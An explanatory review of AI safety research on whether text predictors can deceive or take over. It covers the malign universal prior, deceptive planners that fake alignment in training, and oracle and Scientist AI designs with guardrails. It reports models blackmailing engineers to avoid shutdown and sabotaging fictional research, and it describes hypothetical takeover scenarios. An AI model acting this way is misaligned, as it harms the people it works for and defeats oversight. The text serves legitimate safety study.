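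In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She does not become drunk herself, because then she might confuse one drunk with another and predict them less accurately. They conclude that a model that learned to speak kindly would still be performing, and that whatever was behind the performance would be unknown and not very human.

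The example of the actress supports the view that a model can write a liar's words without being a liar. It is less useful for judging the model's own aims, because an actress has aims before she takes the part, and people disagree about whether a predictor has any. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, which summarizes work by Marks and colleagues, leaves open whether later training gives a model goals beyond writing plausible text.

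### Agents inside the predictor's hypotheses

In 2016, Christiano described a way for a predictor to repeat a deceiver's words even if no deceiver had written any of its training text. His argument concerns an ideal predictor that weighs every computer program that could have produced its data. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. This weighting, called the *universal prior* or *Solomonoff prior*, ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can outweigh a longer one that runs in a second.

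Mark Xu explains the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings might realise that someone elsewhere could be using their universe to make predictions, and look for a way to control what the program outputs. They could output an accurate copy of our data until the predictor relied on the program, and then output a false prediction just before an important decision. The beings think of this plan themselves, so it adds nothing to the program's length. Xu guesses that specifying such a universe might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes.

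Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a good predictor would give this explanation of its data little weight. The beings don't know which world they are trying to influence, so they would have to pick one at random from the worlds that are important and exploitable. A program could pick from the same worlds directly, without simulating any beings, and they argue that such a program would be much simpler. They add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

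Christiano had defended the argument in the comments on Cohen's earlier post, *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. He argued that a particular camera on Earth is awkward for a program to pick out, whereas the beings could look for places in their universe that are easy to read and use many at once. Cohen objected that the beings would have no evidence about how anyone reads their universe. In his example, there are 3⁸⁰ possible sets of output rules, and no amount of intelligence would help them choose between the sets.

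Cohen and Hutter's denial weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. The dispute depends on whether a program that defines "important and exploitable worlds" can be shorter than one that simulates beings who search for them, and nobody has written either program. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but lists many conditions it requires. For example, the beings' universe must be simple, and they must care about influencing other universes. The writer guesses that the prior is probably harmless in practice.

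*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* also points out that no program can compute the universal prior exactly, so the beings couldn't simulate anyone who used it. The argument is weaker still for real language models, which have to produce each word quickly and can't simulate a universe to do it. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano himself thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the advanced systems people will actually build.

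### Would an imitator of people take over?

Cohen and Hutter also give a short argument that imitating people is safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had such control. A machine that gained total control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. They then answer five arguments that an imitator might do so anyway.

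Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that whatever part of it makes those decisions could predict better if it controlled the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter deny that this part would discover this. Its choices have only ever affected a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out, so the simplest account is that they affect nothing else. This is a good reply for a model trained on fixed records, but it is weaker if the model's outputs affect its later inputs, because the part making the decisions could then learn how its choices affect the outside world.

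Hubinger and others argued in 2019 that a planner inside the network could imitate people during training so that training won't change it, then pursue its own aims after release. Cohen and Hutter deny that such a planner would naturally come to believe it was in training, and they deny that it could protect itself. They argue that its only useful job would be to approve the work of the part that imitates people. That job requires no computation, so training should put the planner's share of the network to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. It gives a reason to expect training to gradually remove the planner, but doesn't show how quickly this would happen.

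In 2019, David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter argue that human behaviour wouldn't look optimal to the imitator, because people plainly don't take over the world to finish their work. They also deny that a good imitator would copy people in most situations but switch to optimal behaviour in a few. Both claims hold if the training data covers a wide range of human behaviour.

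They attribute to Yudkowsky the argument that a system able to simulate human planning contains a planner, which will find that controlling people serves its ends. They reply that a system can work out which emails would carry out a plan without sending any. That reply answers the claim that the simulated planner would take over by itself. But if developers connect the model to an email account, the software will send whatever the model predicts the author would write.

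The last argument comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model infers that it is a character in a story about a superintelligence and acts out the ending. Cohen and Hutter deny that this would happen by default. They also argue that a human author couldn't write a plan that would succeed in taking over the world, so a model imitating the author couldn't either. They are probably right about that, but a model playing a fictional AI can still do harm with abilities the human author has, such as writing a threatening letter.

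None of these replies deals with the paper on alignment. Cohen and Hutter's short argument assumes that the model is imitating a human, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worry about a model that predicts an AI.

### How stories about bad AI affect models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text about AI changes how models behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

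This is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled the training text, although their models were far smaller than the leading ones. It suggests a warning that AI will turn against people can be self-fulfilling if the training data contains enough copies of it.

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, much larger models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* reports that some earlier Claude models did so in up to 96 per cent of tests, and that none had done so since Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

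*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced such behaviour, partly by training models on fictional stories about admirable AIs. According to IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*, this reduced how often a model sabotaged fictional cancer research from over 65 per cent to about 45 per cent. These results are better evidence for the remedy than for the cause, because such stories might help even if the bad behaviour had come from somewhere else, such as training on rewards.

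The findings fit the role-play account, in which a model learns from its training text what sort of character an AI is. But Yudkowsky and Soares could accept them too, because a test of behaviour can't show whether training changed only the character or also whatever produces the character.

### Whose deception is it?

A novelist who writes a swindler's letter for a novel deceives nobody, but if someone tears out the page and posts it to a widow, she may lose her savings even though the swindler never existed. When a model predicts a paper that a malign AI would write, that AI is like the swindler. Researchers who pass the paper on to their colleagues are like the person who posts the letter, except that they may not know it is deceptive.

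Anyone who trusts the paper ends up with false beliefs about AI safety and may also wrongly assume the model was predicting human research. The answer to the first question is the same for the predictor and the predicted author, because the text and the audience are the same in both cases.

The predicted author and the predictor differ on the second question. The author chooses words for their effect on readers. Training shaped the predictor only to match existing text, and with the same prompt it would write the same paper whoever was going to read it. However, a capable predictor might have to work out which words would persuade people in order to predict what the author would write. The model would then actually be searching for persuasive text, although training never rewarded it for persuading anyone. Its output would be selected for its effect, in pursuit of the predicted author's aim.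 A weaker model that had only learned the style of misleading papers would not do this search.

The predictor represents the predicted author as believing that its own claims are false. The predictor may represent them as false too, since it could need to represent the truth to predict a skilful lie. But it might only represent the author as untrustworthy, without representing which claims are wrong. Either way, the predictor doesn't intend to mislead anyone, so it doesn't meet the traditional definition of deception. The predicted author would meet that definition if it were real.

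The answers would be different for Christiano's simulated beings. They would choose the false prediction for its effect, knowing it was false, but the predictor would treat it as its own best estimate and be as mistaken as the people who relied on it.

Most people use chatbots, which are trained further after learning to predict text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as trained to earn rewards while staying close to a purely predictive model, and shows that this constraint can fail. If a chatbot misleads someone because misleading answers earned higher rewards, training selected those answers for their effect, even if the chatbot gives them in the voice of a character.

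## Training a predictor that never learns from the effects of its answers

A chatbot trained for rewards can learn to mislead because its training scores the effects of its answers on people. Some researchers have tried to design training that never scores those effects. The simplest of these designs erases some answers before anyone reads them and scores only those answers.

### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

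In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system whose only action is to answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is extremely capable, it would get its highest reward by escaping its makers' control, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give that answer.

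Their *counterfactual oracle* gains nothing by giving it. With some small probability, the program erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise, the program shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if the program erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The best answer is therefore the average value of *F* that the oracle expects if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't affect *F*, so there is only one such value, even if several different answers would each come true once published.

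*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with a diagram of causes and effects. The oracle's reward doesn't depend on anything that happens in the world where people read its answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made between 0 and 25. If the forecast was public, each company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not, because each profitable company then made 30 per cent more than the forecast. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been right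 for the company that would otherwise have made 6, but this training does not steer the network towards that answer.

### The cost of ignoring readers

The counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. People who ask about a danger often want to know this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

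In the pandemic example, officials who read no forecast presumably do nothing, so the oracle predicts many cases with certainty. The officials read the forecast, impose distancing and prevent the outbreak. The forecast turns out wrong, as any forecast would have, but it gave the officials the information they needed. This kind of forecast would be less useful to a depositor in the newspaper example, who wants to know the chance of a bank run now that everyone has read the forecast.

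The design also restricts what people can ask and what they can do after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must test the treatment even when the program has erased the answer, or there will be no result to score it against. Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If the program erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 answers. Readers used to a daily forecast may take a missing one as bad news, and the oracle will then forecast the effects of their alarm.

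*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* confines the erasures to the world model that the machine uses for planning, so no real answers are wasted. The machine then has to rely on that model to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

### Separating facts from claims

Scientist AI, a design from the non-profit LawZero, also keeps readers' reactions out of the training signal, but it is meant to forecast what happens after people read an answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first set out the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that it would be safe. Its central part, the *Predictor*, is a neural network that takes a statement and returns the chance that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the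 Predictor gives a 5 per cent chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

Before training, a program rewrites the data into two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program, or a proven theorem. A *communication act* records that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is recorded only as something the society said in 2025, so the record is true even though the claim is false.

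Most human text consists of communication acts, so the Predictor gets few facts directly. Bengio and colleagues therefore require it to assess whether each claim is true and whether its truth would help explain why the person made it. Suppose a million web pages say that the Earth is flat. A flat Earth might explain the pages but not satellite measurements, while a round Earth with a community of flat-Earth believers explains both. Another million pages should therefore give the Predictor more information about the believers without changing its estimate of the Earth's shape. Users ask their questions in the format reserved for facts, so the answer should be the probability that a statement is true, not what someone would say about it.

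If this works, the Predictor will avoid the misconceptions that base models repeat. But it will work only if the factual format keeps its meaning on subjects where the data contain few measurements, such as people's intentions. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, because one underlying fact can explain what many sources say. They propose tests, such as checking whether the Predictor gives the same probability to a statement and its translation. These tests could catch careless errors, but a Predictor that took the factual format to mean "what a careful expert would conclude" could pass many of them, much as the human simulator gave the vault's owner answers that were consistent but wrong.

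### Learning only from a fixed record

Engineers train a Predictor to aim for the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of theories and giving more weight to those that explain the data better. They fix the data before training begins. In *consequence-invariant training*, nothing may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause. This rules out training on users' reactions. It also rules out the selection that led Krueger's small systems to steer, because engineers may compare versions only on the fixed data.

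Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter mathematical definition, which one of their examples illustrates. A number goes up or down by 1 at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, but always stays between 25 and 75 per cent. Any forecast within those limits is therefore correct. A machine could steer the number towards 10 using only correct forecasts, by announcing 75 per cent whenever the number was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above.

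A Predictor that met the definition could not do this. Before any forecast, the number is equally likely to go up or down, and the two directions are mirror images, so the Predictor has to treat them alike. If it announces 75 per cent when the number is 5, it must announce 25 per cent when the number is −5, which pushes the number away from 10. It could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The definition protects only against steering towards outcomes that have equally likely counterparts, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many real outcomes have them.

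The definition applies to the training process, not to each Predictor it produces, because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors by accident. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to check from a system's behaviour whether the definition is met, and that how the definition relates to the simpler ban on rewarding consequences is not fully worked out.

The effects of published answers can still reach a later Predictor if engineers record what happened after an answer and add it to the next Predictor's training data. When the newspaper retrained its model on the results of its own forecasts, the forecasts drifted towards calm or panic depending on where they began. Scientist AI should be less prone to this if the new records include the forecast, because the next Predictor could then learn that the forecast helped to cause the bank run.

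### Asking what would follow from each answer

The Predictor has to know how its answers affect people, or it will be wrong about anything they influence. Bengio and colleagues have it treat a released answer as an *intervention*, a change that somebody makes from outside. They write the question as

*Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)),

which is the chance of *y*, given the background information *x*, if the system releases the answer *q*.

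If a well-informed forecaster publishes a 90 per cent chance of a run, this suggests that the bank was already in trouble. Under an intervention, the Predictor instead estimates what would happen if someone simply typed "90" into the newspaper. The typed number can change its estimate of how many depositors will queue tomorrow, but not of how many bad loans the bank made last year. Each possible *q* has one correct response, so the Predictor never has to choose between fixed points during training.

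Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, trace this approach to the counterfactual oracle. The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, whereas the Predictor estimates what would happen given each answer it might give. They say that getting these estimates right is still an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts influence the outcome and adding the results to the training data. This would teach the Predictor how such questions work, but may not teach it much about how a frightened public would react.

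### When the system withholds an answer

A surrounding program, the *scaffold*, decides what to release. It includes a *guardrail*, which uses the Predictor to check each answer for harm. The designers specify a harmful event, and the guardrail asks how likely it is if the system releases the answer and how likely it is if the system releases nothing. It then calculates

added risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld),

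counting any negative result as zero. If the added risk reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns "no prediction".

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, and a 30 per cent chance that telling the user would cause serious harm, so the system withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, an added risk of about 3.7 on a natural log scale.

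The guardrail compares an answer with silence, so it protects people only if silence is reasonably safe. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

### Who chooses between self-fulfilling answers

In the newspaper and bank example, an accurate Predictor would report the actual chance of a run after each possible forecast. The scaffold would look for forecasts that remain correct once published and find 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose among them by explicit rules that people have audited, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted chance of harm.

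Suppose the designers have listed a bank run as a harm, the chance of a run is 10 per cent if the newspaper publishes nothing, and the guardrail's threshold is 1:

| Forecast that would be correct | Odds of a run compared with silence | Added risk | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The same | 0 | Allows it |
| 60% | 13.5 times as high | 2.6 | Withholds it |
| 90% | 81 times as high | 4.4 | Withholds it |

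The newspaper publishes 10 per cent, and the bank probably survives. The scaffold, not the Predictor, selected calm over panic because of the effect on depositors. The answer is still selected for its effect, but by a written rule that an auditor can read, which is much better than a selection hidden in a trained network. The people who write the rule therefore decide what happens to the bank.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the system could instead choose a forecast without considering the consequences, for example by picking the one that commits least about the future. The most natural reading of this rule favours 60 per cent, the closest of the three to even odds, which would make a bank run six times as likely as the calm forecast would. The guardrail would stop that forecast only if the designers had thought to list bank runs as a harm.

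Depositors may also react to silence. If they know that the newspaper withholds alarming forecasts, a blank space will alarm them. If the blank space raises the chance of a run to 50 per cent, publishing a forecast of 60 per cent would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The added risk would be 0.4, which the guardrail would allow.

The pandemic example is harder because no forecast is correct once published. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can release the number closest to being correct, which in this example is exactly 50 per cent. The officials act only on forecasts above 50 per cent, so they do nothing and an outbreak is certain. The guardrail allows this forecast because the officials would also have done nothing without one.

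The system has published a 50 per cent chance, although its Predictor's accurate estimate is 100 per cent. Officials who believe the published figure are mistaken, even though the Predictor answered every question honestly. The designers could avoid this by releasing the Predictor's separate forecasts of what happens with and without distancing.

Bengio gave another example in an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If voters trusted an AI so much that they elected whichever candidate it predicted would win, it could name either candidate and be right. He said the guardrail is meant to manage this. But a rule against harm doesn't determine who should win unless the designers count one candidate's victory as a harm. The system should probably give no prediction about such an election.

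### A bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor

Everything so far assumes that the Predictor estimates harm accurately. Training might instead produce one that underestimates it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount compared with always staying silent. They prove that

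chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The definitions of both factors rely on sorting all possible Predictors into bands by *loss*, a measure of how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's internal numbers are random, as they are before training. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

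Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most R_shell times C_bad. If this is true in every band, it is true overall. With an R_shell of one in a billion and a C_bad of 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which is useless. So the safety argument depends on both factors being small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

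### Why the two factors might be small

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to miss the danger in 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

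This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example shows how much independence matters. A single mistaken belief, such as that conversation can't seriously harm a healthy person, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band held that belief, R_shell would be at least 1 per cent. An appendix to the paper gives a more detailed bound, in which the share of dangerous Predictors normally shrinks exponentially as the number of possible questions grows, though this advantage can disappear if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

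In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio defended the argument by asking what evil could come from a randomly initialised network. Such a network could do very little harm, but mainly because it is incompetent. The bound compares a trained Predictor with random networks that have about the same loss, and a random network that predicted that well would be extraordinarily rare and very competent. Researchers can't collect a sample of these networks to see how many are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. The search could show that R_shell is large by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove that R_shell is small, even if it found none.

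The argument about C_bad depends on consequence-invariant training. If no training signal reflects the harm that answers cause, training can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for instance because they share some feature that also helps them fit the data. Bengio and colleagues also require training to include enough questions about harm that underestimating it increases the loss. The argument gives good reason to expect less steering than under reinforcement learning, but it does not quantify C_bad.

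The safety argument also depends on the assumption that the Bayesian posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, so small risks can add up across answers. If each of 100 answers added 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, and these increases accumulated, the odds of harm would become about 22,000 times as high. A proposed remedy is to give the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

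The same assumption supports a simpler result that doesn't involve C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. The bound is meant to cover imperfect Predictors as well, which include every Predictor anyone could build.

### What the bound does not cover

The bound concerns harm from the Predictor's hidden aims, or from errors that happen to work together as if it had such aims. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse by people, inputs designed to trick the system, groups of Predictors that interact, and agents built on top of a Predictor.

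The measure of danger here is the Bayesian posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the real risk. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, a Predictor that calls it harmless counts as safe even if the chemical kills people.

Bengio and colleagues also say that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Users can ask the Predictor about anything that a sentence can express. But if a thief used physics that nobody had described, the Predictor's knowledge of the theft might exist only in internal calculations that correspond to no sentence. They reply that a hidden planner using such knowledge to cause harm would still have to make many coordinated errors about harm, and the bound is meant to show that such errors are unlikely. This reply depends on how well they can show that C_bad and R_shell are small.

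### Objections and replies

A very capable model could work out that self-fulfilling answers exist even if training had never rewarded one. Bengio and colleagues accept this, since the Predictor can't forecast the effects of its answers without understanding them. They argue that this understanding gives it no reason to prefer one effect over another. This is a good reply to the worry that the Predictor would steer on purpose, but another version of the objection doesn't require any preference.

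Suppose someone asks a superintelligent text predictor to complete a passage. Its hypotheses include one in which a hostile AI takes over and fills the solar system with copies of one particular completion, chosen because it turns any model that reads it hostile. If the predictor assigns a high probability to most completions of the passage being copies of this one, it outputs that completion, becomes hostile and brings about the takeover it predicted. The scenario is far-fetched, but it could happen if the predictor merely gave too much weight to a bad hypothesis.

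Scientist AI is less exposed to this because its Predictor judges whether statements are true rather than continuing passages. Bengio and colleagues add that a Predictor that treated a hidden hostile agent as likely should also predict harm from it, so the guardrail would become more cautious. This would help only if the Predictor still treated the agent as likely when estimating harm.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter argued that any powerful generator of hypotheses will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could then act like lasting goals. Treating answers as interventions removes part of this problem, because the question then specifies the answer that the system releases and the Predictor doesn't have to guess it. But the Predictor still has to guess how the system will answer later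 questions, and a mistaken belief about those answers could be self-fulfilling. An example is the belief that the box on the desk always gives the answer that leads to the most paperclips.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier bound on harm that Bengio and others published in 2025. That bound holds only if the true theory of the world is among those the system considers, and the critic argues that checking this is equivalent to solving the original safety problem. The 2026 bound does not formally need this condition, because it measures harm using the posterior. But anyone who wants to know about real harm still has to trust the posterior, and the argument that it is accurate assumes a correct theory is available. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. That makes it plausible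 that a correct theory is among them, but it doesn't show that a real Predictor would find it.

The argument about R_shell resembles the argument that training will produce scheming AI because so many possible systems would scheme. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* rejects that argument and concludes that such counting provides almost no evidence. Bengio and colleagues also count possible systems, but they argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. Their argument is better in one respect, because it includes a separate factor, C_bad, for how training changes the count. But without an estimate of C_bad, the rarity of dangerous Predictors among random networks is weak evidence of how often training would produce one.

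*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a response to the 2025 proposal, raises two practical problems. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold that answer if its designers had specified the right harm. The post also argues that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, because the same correlations fit several causal explanations. A commenter replied that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio answered in the interview that the Predictor can learn from records of what other people and machines did and what happened next. Published experiments are such records, so the objection applies mainly to questions that require new experiments, which the scaffold would have to arrange.

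Bengio also intends to build agents from the Predictor. A scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then choose an action. He argues that such an agent could have similar safety guarantees. But *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that no theorem about training can stop other people from adding their own scaffold. A company could add one that uses an honest Predictor to pick advertisements, true or false, much as the campaign manager could use a model to pick messages for voters.

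### What has been built so far

The experiment with 26 invented companies tested the counterfactual oracle. The 2026 paper on Scientist AI provides requirements and proofs but no experiments. It doesn't give a finished method for rewriting the data, and it leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is building the system step by step and testing each component at increasing scales.

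In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio described plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and to further train existing models on the rewritten data. Further training is cheaper than training a leading model from scratch, but the mathematical guarantees would not apply because they require a network that starts from random values. By then, LawZero had raised about 35 million dollars from philanthropists and hoped to get hundreds of millions with help from governments. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

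Small models would be enough to test whether the Predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers. Researchers could release forecasts at random on harmless questions, as Gower-Winter and Krempl propose for other prediction models, and check whether the outcomes match what the Predictor predicted would follow from each one.
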